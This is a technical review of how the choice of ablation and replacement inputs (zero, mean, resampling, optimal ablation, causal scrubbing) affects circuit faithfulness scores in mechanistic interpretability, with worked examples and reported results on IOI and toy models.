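Zero ablation is the simplest choice because it needs no other inputs. It also removes the most, which suits a researcher who wants to find everything the model needs for the behaviour. But *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for the network. If a head's output always stays near 4, later components have adapted to that level, and replacing it with 0 can disrupt them regardless of what information the head carries.

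Mean ablation keeps the head's average output and removes the variation around it. The result depends on which inputs the researcher averages over. If the inputs were web pages, the average would be close to 0, so mean ablation would act much like zero ablation. Miller and colleagues agreed when a commenter made this point under their post about their study of circuit scores.

Redwood Research prefers resampling and has three objections to both zero and mean ablation. First, both can give the network values it never otherwise receives. In the example, the head never writes 4 on an IOI prompt, so the later components were not trained to respond sensibly to that value.

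Mean ablation can increase or reduce a model's error, even if the ablated module is irrelevant. Suppose a model predicts a quantity and gives larger answers when one of its modules is fixed at its mean. On data where the model tends to guess too high, the ablation increases the error, which makes the module look useful. On data where the model guesses too low, the same ablation reduces the error.

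The third objection is that a constant removes variation the model may rely on. Redwood Research describes a model trained with dropout, which randomly turns off parts of a network during training. The model normally uses modules M1 and M2, but when M2 is off, M3 takes over and does almost as well. If M2's mean output is zero, both zero and mean ablation activate M3, and M2 appears to do nothing. Resampling leaves M2 active but with the wrong values, so M3 stays inactive and performance falls.

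Resampling has its own drawback because it replaces the true value with a specific false one. In the example with the head, suppose that a 5 puts the right name's logit 2 nats above the other name's, a 3 puts it 2 nats below, and a 4 leaves them level. Mean ablation then gives a log loss of 1 bit. Resampling gives 0.18 bits when it draws a 5 and 3.07 bits when it draws a 3, or 1.63 bits on average. The average logit difference is zero in both cases, so it can't distinguish the two methods. The extra 0.63 bits come from log loss's penalty for confident mistakes, which also made shuffled labels a worse baseline than a calibrated guess.

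The commenter under Miller and colleagues' post asked whether anyone would want mean ablation except as an approximation to resampling that takes less compute. If $f(x, y)$ is the result for reference input $x$ when the ablated parts have activations $y$, mean ablation computes $f(x, \mathbb{E}[y])$. Resampling many times and averaging the results gives $\mathbb{E}[f(x, y)]$. The two are equal when $f$ is linear in $y$, but log loss is not linear in $y$. Miller and colleagues replied that one might want mean ablation for its own sake, since resampling pushes the model towards a particular wrong output.

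Resampling doesn't fully solve the problem of unfamiliar values either. Each replacement activation occurs naturally on some input, but its combination with the reference input's activations may not. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push a network's representations away from their natural distribution. It also constructed cases in which such an intervention activates a hidden pathway and still produces the behaviour the hypothesis predicted. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), Vaidyanathan and colleagues showed that patching estimates contain interaction effects, which grow with the distance between the original and replacement activations. Both results are reasons to choose replacement inputs that closely resemble the reference input.

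### Optimal ablation

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) choose the replacement by asking how well the model could perform without the component. They divide the harm a replacement can do into deletion, which is the loss of information about the reference input, and spoofing, which is the insertion of misleading information. Spoofing either makes the model process the prompt as a different one or gives it a combination of signals that did not occur in training. Because they want to measure only deletion, they look for the replacement that causes the least spoofing.

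Let $M(x)$ be the full model's output, $M_a(x)$ its output when the component has the constant value $a$ on every input, and $\delta$ a distance between outputs. The optimal constant is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\delta\big(M_a(x),\, M(x)\big)\big].$$

Li and Janson find it by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

With zero, mean and resampling ablation, as with $a^*$, the replacement is independent of the reference input, so they have zero mutual information. Li and Janson call this total ablation and prove that no total ablation does less damage than $a^*$. The expected damage from a random replacement that is independent of the input is an average of the damage done by each possible value, so it can't be lower than the minimum. Any damage beyond that of $a^*$ must be spoofing, because $a^*$ already removes all the information.

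Li and Janson ablated each attention head and MLP in GPT-2 small separately on the IOI task. For the median component, optimal ablation did 33% as much damage as mean ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 11% as much as zero ablation. By their definition, then, most of the importance that the older methods assign to a typical component comes from spoofing.

Counterfactual ablation came closest of the other methods, with a ratio of 89%. This form of resampling takes the activation from a prompt matched to the reference, here the same sentence with random names. The ablation is only partial because the replacement still carries information about the rest of the sentence. The method also requires a suitable matched prompt. For prompts such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18", researchers change the first year to end in 01, which makes every numerical completion valid. Li and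 Janson note that such pairs may not exist for broader behaviours.

Adding noise to an input also ablates it only partially. Li and Janson tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL with prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". The model gave the right answer an average probability of 30.6%. Adding noise to the subject's token vectors lowered this to 12.3%, and replacing them with a fitted constant lowered it to 8.7%. They then restored five neighbouring attention layers at a time to see which brought the answer back. With the constant, the best group restored 42.6% of the lost probability, and a stretch of apparently unimportant layers restored 1.7% on average. With noise, the figures were 20.2% and 7.0%, which makes it much less clear where the recall happens.

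The constants fitted in optimal ablation might account for some of the performance credited to the circuit. To check this, *Optimal ablation for interpretability* compares random circuits with circuits that a search algorithm found separately for each kind of ablation. For each task below, the first two columns give the KL divergence from the full model, and the third gives the share of the gap between the random circuits and the full model that the best circuit closes.

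| Ablation | IOI: random | IOI: found | IOI: share | Years: random | Years: found | Years: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.53 | 0.264 | 94% | 1.01 | 0.033 | 97% |
| Resampling | 6.53 | 1.779 | 73% | 2.11 | 0.056 | 97% |
| Counterfactual | 4.26 | 0.191 | 96% | 1.79 | 0.021 | 99% |
| Optimal | 2.72 | 0.176 | 94% | 0.90 | 0.029 | 97% |

Fitting the constants lowers the divergence of random circuits but leaves them far from the full model, so the constants alone can't explain the low divergence of the circuits that the search found. The table also shows that the baseline depends on the ablation method. Optimal ablation has the lowest divergence on IOI but not the highest share, because its random circuits also have lower divergence.

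Li and Janson also argue from the circuits that researchers had found by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size as the hand-found IOI circuit had a divergence only 29% lower. Under the other three methods, the search found circuits with fewer edges and a divergence 84–85% lower. Li and Janson conclude that the older methods penalise the hand-found circuits for spoofing. This assumes that those circuits are nearly right, which is doubtful for IOI, because reproducing most of GPT-2 small's errors took 63 additions to the circuit.

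Redwood Research's dropout example also applies to optimal ablation. The best constant for M2 is one that activates M3, so M2 again appears almost useless. This correctly answers Li and Janson's question, because the model can do nearly as well without M2, but it is misleading for someone who wants to know how the model normally gets its answer.

Implementations of optimal ablation also differ. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, fits a constant for each component before the search for a circuit and reuses it throughout, whereas Li and Janson fit the constants together with the circuit. A constant that works best when the rest of the network runs normally may not work best once most of the network is ablated, so MIB's constants are not guaranteed to do the least damage to a circuit.

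### The pool of replacement inputs defines the task

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give an example of how the pool matters, using the prompt "The organization estimates that N-", where N is a number from 0 to 100. GPT-2 tends to continue with a somewhat larger number, especially a round one. To find the heads that use N, they took each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads in turn and ran all paths through it on a replacement input. They did this once with another number in place of N and once with random noise added to the input.

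Without any intervention, the model gives an 88.1% probability to a numerical completion.

| Ablated | Probability of a number, with noise | Probability of a number, with another N |
|---|---|---|
| Head 5.6 | 82.5% | 88.0% |
| Head 6.1 | 83.9% | 88.3% |
| All heads | 26.9% | 88.1% |

The two heads look relevant under noise and irrelevant when another number replaces N. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest that they help the model recognise that the token before the hyphen is a number. Noise can turn that token into something that doesn't represent a number, whereas exchanging 40 and 70 still leaves a number there. A researcher studying how the model picks a suitable number can therefore use the number-replacement test to exclude these heads, but would need something like the noise test to study why the model continues with a number at all.

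Noise did much more damage to the model's prediction that a number would come next, while swapping in another number did much more damage to its prediction of which number, so neither test is simply a stronger version of the other. When the researchers ablated all the heads, the KL divergence among numerical completions was 0.883 with noise and 3.393 with the swap.

Path patching with another number identified fewer heads overall. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest this could be because the network's activations stay closer to normal. But they point out that without a known mechanism, nobody can say which map of the heads is more accurate.

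Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer, so the network's mechanism is known. Miller and colleagues studied a Tracr model called X-Proportion, which reads a string of letters and computes, at each position, the proportion of letters so far that are "x". For "y, x, z, x, w" it returns 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4. It uses only the input, one MLP, one attention head and the output.

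The attention head has an edge directly from the input, and the only information it uses from that edge is the position of each token. Positions are the same for every string of the same length, so resampling leaves them unchanged. The model still works, and the edge appears unnecessary. Zero ablation deletes the positions and the model fails, so the edge appears necessary. Whether the "true" circuit includes the edge therefore depends on the ablation method, even though every weight in the model is known. According to Miller and colleagues, the choice depends on whether working out positions is part of the task.

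Conmy and colleagues, who developed ACDC, tested three search algorithms on X-Proportion and another compiled model. They took the edges needed under zero ablation as the correct answer, but the algorithms searched with resampling or an approximation to it, and none fully recovered the circuit. Miller and colleagues changed the correct answer to the edges needed under resampling, and adapted two of the algorithms to score edges instead of nodes. All three then recovered both circuits perfectly. The original results therefore depended on the mismatch between zero ablation and resampling as well as on the quality of the algorithms.

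### What moves the 87%

There is no program to compare the IOI circuit with, only Wang and colleagues' score of 87%. To get this score, they ablated the heads outside the circuit, as well as the circuit's own heads at token positions where the circuit gives them no role. They used averages over prompts with three unrelated names as replacements. Miller and colleagues changed parts of this procedure but kept the circuit the same.

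| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate the edges outside the circuit instead of the heads | Rises to nearly 150% |
| Take activations from one other prompt instead of an average | Falls |
| Ablate at all token positions, ignoring those in the circuit | Falls |
| Average over more prompts to get the replacement | Rises |
| Use only prompts that mention the repeated name first | Higher than with the other order |
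| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Rises |

The first change matters most, because Wang and colleagues specified the circuit as a set of connections but tested it as a set of heads. Ablating the other heads leaves every connection among the 26 heads intact, including some that are not part of the circuit, such as those from the previous-token heads to the name movers. So the 87% figure is for a larger circuit than the one they described. The circuit they described produces a logit difference almost 50% larger than the full model's.

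If activations have variance $\sigma^2$ across prompts, an average over $n$ prompts still has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Resampling is the case $n = 1$, and the score rises with $n$, so the results for single prompts and averages are consistent. Miller and colleagues could reproduce the 87% with an average over only about four prompts. They suspect that such a small average still pushes the model towards particular wrong names, while a larger one just removes the information.

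The order of averaging and dividing matters because some prompts have a very small logit difference in the full model. Suppose the full model's differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 98%, while averaging the separate percentages, 75% and 1,000%, gives 538%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, which stops one prompt from dominating the score but also hides how much scores vary between prompts. Miller and colleagues found scores in the tens of thousands of percent on individual prompts. Such extreme values probably result more from small denominators than from the circuit's behavior. However, scores for the middle half of the prompts also spanned up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

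Two other circuits were just as sensitive. One is in the four-layer model that completes Python documentation. Researchers originally tested this circuit by replacing the activations of all other heads with those from another prompt. The model then got 58% of prompts right, compared with 56% for the full model. Ablating edges instead of whole heads lowered the score when the replacement activations came from another prompt, but raised it when they were averages. Restricting the circuit to the token positions its discoverers specified lowered the score sharply, which suggests that the model does a good deal of computation at other positions.

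The other circuit recalls which of three sports a famous athlete plays, in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. When Miller and colleagues mean-ablated the whole model, its accuracy was 33%, as expected by chance. When they resampled the whole model, its accuracy was 0%, because the replacement prompt always named an athlete from a different sport. Resampling everything outside the circuit also gave 0%, although the circuit had done much better under mean ablation. The replacement rule affects both the baseline and the circuit's score, so subtracting the baseline doesn't remove the rule's effect. This result doesn't refute the original study, which was meant to find where the model recalls the fact, not to describe a complete circuit.

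Researchers can also test a circuit in the opposite direction, by running the model on the replacement input and restoring the circuit's activations from the reference input. Both tests measure whether the circuit is sufficient, but the second is easier to pass because the restored activations can influence the output through edges outside the circuit. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same combination of choices.

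Miller and colleagues conclude that when a claim about a circuit is specific, the test should match it. A circuit defined by edges should be tested by ablating edges, and one that specifies token positions should be tested by ablating at the other positions. They don't think any one kind of replacement value is correct in general. Zero ablation would suit a circuit meant to explain whether the model outputs a name, and mean ablation would suit one meant to explain only which name it chooses. A commenter argued more strongly that a clear enough question always has a correct kind of ablation, and Miller and colleagues agreed. The scores' sensitivity is therefore less of a problem if researchers state which question they are asking, but most of the changes in the table above would be easy to miss in a methods section.

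### Newer models and sparser circuits

More recent work finds the same sensitivity in larger models. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) fine-tuned models so that a behaviour would depend on fewer edges, and replaced the activations on pruned edges with those from a matched prompt with a different answer. With these replacements, the final circuits for completing Python documentation were right on 97–100% of prompts in Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B. With mean ablation, a 512-edge circuit in Llama-3.2-1B was still right on 92% of prompts, but a 512-edge circuit in Llama-3.2-3B and a 64-edge circuit in Gemma-3-1B were right on 0%.

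The fine-tuning is not the main cause, because circuits from the original models were about as sensitive when they left out a similar share of the edges. The circuits that still scored well under other replacement rules generally kept most of the network. Senthil Kumar interprets this to mean that sensitivity increases with the number of ablated edges. If so, the scores of the compact circuits that researchers most want depend most on the replacement values.

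Node-level and edge-level tests also gave different scores in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, which tested circuits for copying a token from earlier in a sequence in five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters). Keeping every outgoing edge of each selected component, instead of only the selected edges, raised the circuits' accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. For the IOI circuit, the stricter edge-level test had given the higher score, but only because the logit difference overshot, which accuracy can't do.

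Zero ablation can make the wrong components score well. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) compared sets of heads in Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters and reported that faithfulness varied more under zero ablation than under mean ablation. In the larger model, a comparison set called "Near-zero" preserved the most accuracy on several languages when all other heads were set to zero, but removing that set did much less damage than removing the circuit. The likely reasons are that the set is redundant or that zeroing the other heads removed some that were interfering.

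Mean ablation remains popular partly because circuits pass it more easily. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) used it for models trained with most of their weights at zero, and acknowledged that it is a weaker test than drawing replacements from the whole distribution of training text. In early experiments, the circuits did much worse on the stronger test. The paper argues that the loss of rigour is acceptable and that mean ablation gives more complete circuits than patching from a matched prompt. This fits the X-Proportion case, since a matched prompt preserves whatever it shares with the reference, and the circuit can leave out the parts that compute those shared features.

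In some cases the choice hardly matters. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that learns from examples in its prompt to add one to every sum. Ablating the attention heads responsible reduced its accuracy on this altered task to 0% and raised its accuracy on ordinary addition to 100%. The result was the same with zero, mean and prompt-specific replacements.

Some methods can be less sensitive than others to the choice of replacement. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for the backup heads that take over in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit when other heads fail. It scored each ranking of heads by AUC, the chance that the ranking places a random backup head above a random other head. Ranking heads by ablating them one at a time gave an AUC of 0.60 with zeros, 0.69 with resampling, 0.70 with noise and 0.75 with means. The paper's conditional ranking stayed between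 0.94 and 0.97 under all four. It is therefore useful to repeat a test with several kinds of replacement, because agreement between them makes it less likely that the result depends on one artificial value.

Benchmarks simply fix the rule for choosing replacements. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), MIB assigns each test input a specific replacement input, so that all circuits are tested on the same pairs. This makes the scores comparable but doesn't show how they would change under another rule. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead defines a circuit as patching-robust if its output stays within a chosen tolerance for every replacement from a continuous range of inputs. A verification program proves this mathematically, so the result doesn't depend on which replacements a researcher sampled, although the researcher still chooses the range.

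### One replacement input or several?

A researcher whose hypothesis leaves out many components must also specify whether they all run on the same replacement input. Redwood Research gives an example with two important nodes, each of which has two unimportant inputs. The researcher could use one replacement input for all four, one for each pair, or four separate ones. Redwood Research considers all three options reasonable and treats them as tests of slightly different hypotheses. Causal scrubbing uses one for each pair by default, while path patching uses one for all unimportant inputs.

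The main argument for separate draws is that they permit more swaps, which makes the hypothesis more specific. They also make it easier to reason about correlations between the inputs. Redwood Research imagines rival researchers improving on each other's hypotheses. Each side should be able to demand that certain components share a draw, which is only possible if they don't share one already.

Redwood Research nevertheless does not draw a separate replacement input for every unimportant component. One reason is that a researcher can write the same network with more or fewer nodes, and with separate draws each version would give a different test. Redwood Research also wants the network's inputs to stay "somewhat reasonable", with some of their usual correlations, although it isn't sure which ones matter.

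The problem with rewriting is clearest for an error term. Suppose a model's output is the correct value plus an error $e$ with mean zero and variance $s^2$. If the researcher replaces $e$ with the error from another input, as with the interference in Redwood Research's toy model, the variance is still $s^2$, so the mean squared error doesn't change.

Now write the error as two equal halves, $e = \tfrac{e}{2} + \tfrac{e}{2}$. This changes nothing about the model. If both halves come from the same input, they add up to a complete error again. If they come from two inputs with independent errors $e_1$ and $e_2$, the variance is

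$$\mathrm{Var}\!\left(\frac{e_1}{2} + \frac{e_2}{2}\right) = \frac{s^2}{4} + \frac{s^2}{4} = \frac{s^2}{2}.$$

The halves are perfectly correlated in the real model, but drawing them separately breaks that correlation, so the scrubbed model has half the real model's mean squared error. With $n$ equal parts, the variance would be $s^2/n$, so a researcher could make the error almost disappear by writing it as a sum of more parts.

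Suppose the correct values have a variance of 2 and $s^2 = 1$. The model's mean squared error is then 1, and shuffling its outputs raises the error to $2 + 2 + 1 = 5$. With a shared draw, the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. With separate draws, its error is 0.5, so it recovers $(5 - 0.5)/(5 - 1) = 112.5\%$. If the hypothesis also left out something useful, and this added 0.5 to the error, the score would be exactly 100%.

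Redwood Research's default prevents this when both halves feed directly into the same important node, because they then get the same replacement input, but not when they reach the output through different nodes. Using one replacement input for everything gives the same result however the researcher splits the term. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give this as one reason for doing so, arguing that if a component is unimportant, the parts that add up to it should be unimportant together.

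Their next argument concerns networks that spread a computation over several components. Suppose three components all compute the same function $f$, and a later node takes the average. With a shared replacement input $x_c$, the average is $f(x_c)$, a value the node could produce in normal use. With three separately drawn inputs, the node averages three different values, and the result may be unlike anything that later parts of the network have received. As the number of components grows, this average approaches the mean of $f$. Separate draws then act like mean ablation and have the same problem of producing unfamiliar values.

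Breaking a correlation can also make a model look worse. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe a layer that erases its input by adding approximately $-x$ to the residual stream, which already contains $x$. Together the two paths contribute nothing, so a researcher should be able to leave both out. With a shared draw they contribute $x_c - x_c = 0$. With separate draws they contribute the difference between two unrelated inputs, whose variance is twice that of $x$. The general formula covers both this case and the split error:

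$$\mathrm{Var}(u + v) = \mathrm{Var}(u) + \mathrm{Var}(v) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(u, v).$$

Separate draws remove the covariance between $u$ and $v$, which reduces the variance when they tend to move together and increases it when they tend to cancel.

Running several components on the same replacement input can also hide the model's dependence on their agreement. For example, two heads might each detect the language of a text, and a later component might disrupt the prediction whenever they disagree. The model makes no other use of the two heads, and on ordinary text they always agree. If both run on the same replacement text, they still agree, the output doesn't change, and the claim that neither head matters scores 100%. If each runs on a separately drawn text, with English and French equally likely, they disagree half the time and performance falls.

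The agreement is the same on every input in the pool, as with the token positions in X-Proportion, so the shared draw can't remove it. Whether that makes the score of 100% wrong depends on what the researcher wants to explain. The heads are irrelevant to how predictions differ between texts, but they belong in a list of everything the model needs to make those predictions.

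## How a wrong explanation can score well

The two language-detecting heads passed the test because both ran on the same replacement text. Other false or incomplete explanations can pass even when the resampling rule suits the question. A hypothesis implies that certain swaps will leave the behaviour unchanged, and the score measures how accurate that prediction is. In the discussion under *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, one of the method's developers pointed out that false hypotheses can lead to true predictions. The developer regretted presenting causal scrubbing as a test of hypotheses and would have preferred to describe it as a way to work out one strong prediction that a researcher can compare with the truth.

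### Enough parts, but not all of them

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe a behaviour that depends on a majority vote among identical voters. Suppose there are five voters and a hypothesis includes three of them. In the test, those three vote as they would on the reference input, and the other two vote as they would on the replacement input. The three always win, so the hypothesis explains 100% of the behaviour. So does each of the other nine ways to choose three voters. A hypothesis that includes only two voters explains 0%, because the remaining three always outvote them.

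The 100% shows that the three voters are sufficient to produce the behaviour, but not that they are complete, meaning that nothing else in the network helps produce it. If someone disabled one or two of the named voters to stop the behaviour, the unnamed voters would help the rest keep it going. Something like this happened when Wang and colleagues knocked out the name mover heads and the logit difference barely fell.

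Real components are rarely identical, but an incomplete explanation can still score well if they agree most of the time. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe several correlated heuristics whose combined output passes through a function that levels off, such as the one that turns logits into probabilities. If five heuristics each add 2 to a logit, the total is 10 and the probability is 0.99995. If one of them runs on a replacement input and subtracts 2, the total is 6 and the probability is still 0.9975. Leaving out a fifth of the mechanism therefore raises log loss by less than a hundredth of a bit. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues would by default prefer the smaller of two explanations with the same score, so the usual preference for compact circuits favours the incomplete one.

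An explanation can also score well because it leaves out parts of the model that hurt performance. Redwood Research considers a heuristic that doesn't always apply, together with circuits that suppress it when it would mislead. On inputs where the heuristic is right, those circuits only make the output worse. Suppose that on such inputs the heuristic raises the right answer's logit by 3, a second mechanism raises it by 1 and an inhibitory circuit lowers it by 1, and that each contribution averages zero on replacement inputs. The right answer's logit then averages 3 for both the full model and the heuristic alone, so a hypothesis that names only the heuristic scores 100%, and the researcher has no reason to look for the second mechanism.

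### Smuggling in the answer

In the next failure, the explanation makes the model look far more capable than it is. Redwood Research illustrates this with a guessing game. The model receives a number and a mode, which is equally likely to be EASY or HARD. It has to give the last bit of the number's hash, a scrambled version of the number that looks random to anyone who can't compute the hash.

| Mode | Correct answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
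|---|---|---|---|
| EASY | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| HARD | 10 | −20 | 0 |

This model can't compute hashes, so its guesses are right half the time. A guess scores an average of $(2 - 1)/2 = 0.5$ points in EASY mode and $(10 - 20)/2 = -5$ in HARD mode. The model does best by guessing in EASY mode and answering "I don't know" in HARD mode, which averages $(0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25$ points.

Suppose we hypothesize, falsely, that the model outputs its guess in EASY mode and the correct answer in HARD mode. This hypothesis sorts all inputs into two classes. Class 1 contains the EASY inputs on which the model guesses 1 and the HARD inputs whose correct answer is 1, in equal numbers. Class 0 has the same makeup, with 0 in place of 1. Causal scrubbing replaces each reference input with a random member of its class.

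- Suppose the reference is HARD and its correct answer is 1. Half of the draws are HARD, and the model says "I don't know" and gets 0. The other half are EASY inputs on which the model guesses 1. This happens to be the correct answer for the reference, so it earns 10. The average is 5.
- Suppose the reference is EASY and the model would guess 1. Half of the draws are HARD and earn 0. On the other half the model guesses 1, which is right for the reference half the time and so earns 0.5 on average. The overall average is 0.25.

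The calculation for class 0 is the same, so the scrubbed model's average is

$$\frac{5 + 0.25}{2} = 2.625,$$

more than ten times what the real model earns. The model hasn't learned anything about hashes. The hypothesis uses the correct answers to decide which inputs count as interchangeable, and the answers reach the output through that choice.

In this case the score would be suspicious because it exceeds 100%. Shuffling the model's outputs gives 0.25 points in EASY mode and −2.5 in HARD mode, an average of −1.125. Relative to this baseline, the false hypothesis recovers $3.75/1.375 = 273\%$ of the performance. But the surplus can offset omissions elsewhere, as with the split error term. If the hypothesis also left out something worth 2.375 points, it would score exactly 100%.

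Comparing outputs instead of points shows that the high score is misleading. The scrubbed model gives the same output as the real one on only half of the inputs. Shuffled outputs match on 37.5%, so on this measure the hypothesis closes only 20% of the gap between shuffled outputs and a perfect match.

### Features that always occur together

In the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", the right name, Mary, is both the name that occurs only once and the name of the person who isn't giving. These two descriptions pick out the same name in every prompt built on this template. They therefore sort the prompts into the same classes and permit the same swaps, so a component that tracks one will pass a test designed for the other. Redwood Research lists this as a limitation of causal scrubbing. Distinguishing the two features requires prompts in which they don't match,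 such as "John and Mary went to Mary's shop, and John gave the bag to", where both names occur twice.

Features that nearly always agree are almost as hard to separate. Suppose a component reports feature A, the output depends only on that report, and the researcher thinks the component reports feature B. Each feature is present in half of the inputs, and they agree on a proportion $a$ of them. The test draws an input that matches the reference on B. It also matches on A if the features agree on both inputs or disagree on both, which has a probability of $a^2 + (1-a)^2$. A random draw would match half the time, so the share explained is

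$$\frac{a^2 + (1-a)^2 - \tfrac12}{1 - \tfrac12} = (2a - 1)^2.$$

If the features agree on 95% of inputs, the wrong label scores 81%. If they agree on 99%, it scores 96%, which most researchers would take as confirmation.

How much the wrong label matters depends on where the explanation will be used. Two mechanisms that behave identically on the test data may behave very differently on other inputs. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* concludes that an interpretation is only as reassuring as "the most malicious implementation compatible with it".

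### False hypotheses about known graphs

To check a score against the truth, researchers need a network whose mechanism they already know. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* used small, handwritten computational graphs with no training. It ran causal scrubbing on hypotheses known to be right or wrong, with 10,000 random draws for each.

In the first experiment, the graph added four digits in a fixed order, and the 24 hypotheses covered every possible order. The correct hypothesis had a mean squared error of 0, compared with 68.2 for shuffled labels. Swapping the first two digits didn't change the loss, because the graph adds those two to each other. Otherwise, the loss rose with the number of intermediate sums a hypothesis got wrong.

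Two other false hypotheses recovered the full loss. In one experiment, the task was "exclusive or" (XOR), where the correct answer is 1 if exactly one of two input bits is 1. The model returns the first bit, which is right half the time. The false hypothesis was that it returns the second. Causal scrubbing then keeps the second bit and draws a random first bit, so the model is still right half the time. The measured loss was 0.51, against 0.50 for the real model. This example is weaker than it looks, because shuffled labels also give a loss of 0.50. Since the real model does no better than that baseline, the share of loss explained would be zero divided by zero.

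The other experiment avoids that problem. Each input is three digits followed by 1 or −1, and the correct answer is the sum of all four numbers. The model's answer is always 2 too high, so its mean absolute error is 2. The hypothesis is that the last number doesn't matter.

| Last number in the reference | Last number in the draw | Share of cases | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either | The same | 50% | 2 |
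| 1 | −1 | 25% | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 25% | 4 |

A hypothesis that ignores the last of the four inputs explains 100% by the usual formula, because the average error is still 2 after scrubbing, while shuffled labels give 6. If we compare outputs instead, the scrubbed output differs from the real one by 1 on average, against about 5.8 for shuffled outputs, so the hypothesis explains about 83%. This share is still high because the last input is a small part of the sum.

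Both false hypotheses pass because scrubbing lowers the loss on some inputs, which offsets the damage on others in the average. This can only happen if the model makes errors to begin with. If its loss is zero on every input, scrubbing can't improve any of them. The post therefore advises caution with models that perform poorly on the task. It doesn't say how often such cancellation occurs in trained networks.

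### Eighty-five circuits for one function

The wrong hypotheses so far could be checked against a known mechanism. A trained network may have many explanations that pass every test, and no known mechanism to compare them with. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted such explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively.

Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained to compute XOR. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 of them gave the right answer every time. They then looked for ways to read each of these circuits as logic gates, such as "and" and "or", by checking which gates fitted each neuron's activations. The 85 circuits had 45,543 valid readings in total, an average of 536 each.

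Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. XOR can be computed in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that not both are. Another is to check whether either "first but not second" or "second but not first" is true. They took two candidate algorithms and, for each, searched for sets of neurons where swapping activations had exactly the effects the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, and together they fitted the network in 159 places.

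As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. No network had exactly one explanation when the search started from circuits, and fewer than 2% did when it started from algorithms. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decline levelled off after four gates.

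The count of 85 somewhat overstates the disagreement. One circuit can contain another, so the 85 circuits may not be 85 different mechanisms. The circuit test is also lenient, since it requires only the right answer on a function with four possible inputs. The results that start from algorithms are harder to dismiss, because swapping activations inside the network should distinguish between rival algorithms.

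The implications for large models are less clear. Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone, any of which could complete an explanation of the whole network. They accept that language models may be different, but think anyone who says the problem disappears with size should have to show why.

### When the worse circuit gets the better score

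If many circuits pass, researchers need the score to rank them sensibly. Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026) by comparing circuits of equal size. They used four tasks in pretrained language models, including IOI, and ten small models with known mechanisms from the InterpBench benchmark. For each task, the reference circuit was either the published one or the known mechanism.

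Each circuit had one score for faithfulness and another for held-out behaviour. Faithfulness was the circuit's KL divergence from the full model on 100 prompts, where lower is better. Held-out behaviour was usually how often the circuit gave the full model's answer on 100 other prompts, with everything outside the circuit resampled. In the task of completing a date range, it was how often the circuit gave a valid later year. A pair of circuits counts as misranked if the one with the better faithfulness score has the worse held-out behaviour.

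In the first experiment, Geng and colleagues made rival circuits without a search algorithm, by removing some components from the reference and adding the same number from elsewhere. Under resampling, faithfulness misranked between 1.7% and 8.7% of the pairs of reference and rival on the four language-model tasks. Zero ablation, which replaces activations with zeros, could be far worse. On one InterpBench task, it misranked 72% of the pairs. In those pairs, the higher-scoring circuit reproduced the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average than the known mechanism, which reproduced 99.9% of them.

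The second experiment used circuits from four automated search methods. These are the results under resampling for the language-model tasks.

| Search method | Misranked pairs of reference and found circuit | Misranked pairs of found circuits | Average loss of held-out behaviour, found pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 5.6% | 15.9% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 42.4% | 24.4% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 11.1% | 20.6% | 0.9 points |
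| Edge-SP | 15.0% | 13.2% | 2.0 points |

The last column shows that most of these mistakes were small. Geng and colleagues ran each of the 100 test prompts with three replacement inputs, so a task with one answer per prompt yields 300 answers, each worth 0.33 points. That was also the average loss for misranked reference pairs on IOI under resampling in the first experiment. Some disagreement between KL divergence and the answers is expected, because KL divergence depends on the whole output distribution, while a tiny change near a tie can flip the answer. The results under resampling are therefore better evidence that faithfulness can't separate nearly equal circuits than that it regularly gives bad ones high scores. But 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs of rivals on the language-model tasks in the first experiment involved a loss of at least five points.

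Even when several formulas agree, they can all favor the worse circuit. Across all three kinds of replacement, 15,948 comparisons were made between circuits that search methods found on the language-model tasks. In 1,354 of them, KL divergence, the logit difference and the difference in probabilities all gave the worse circuit the better score.

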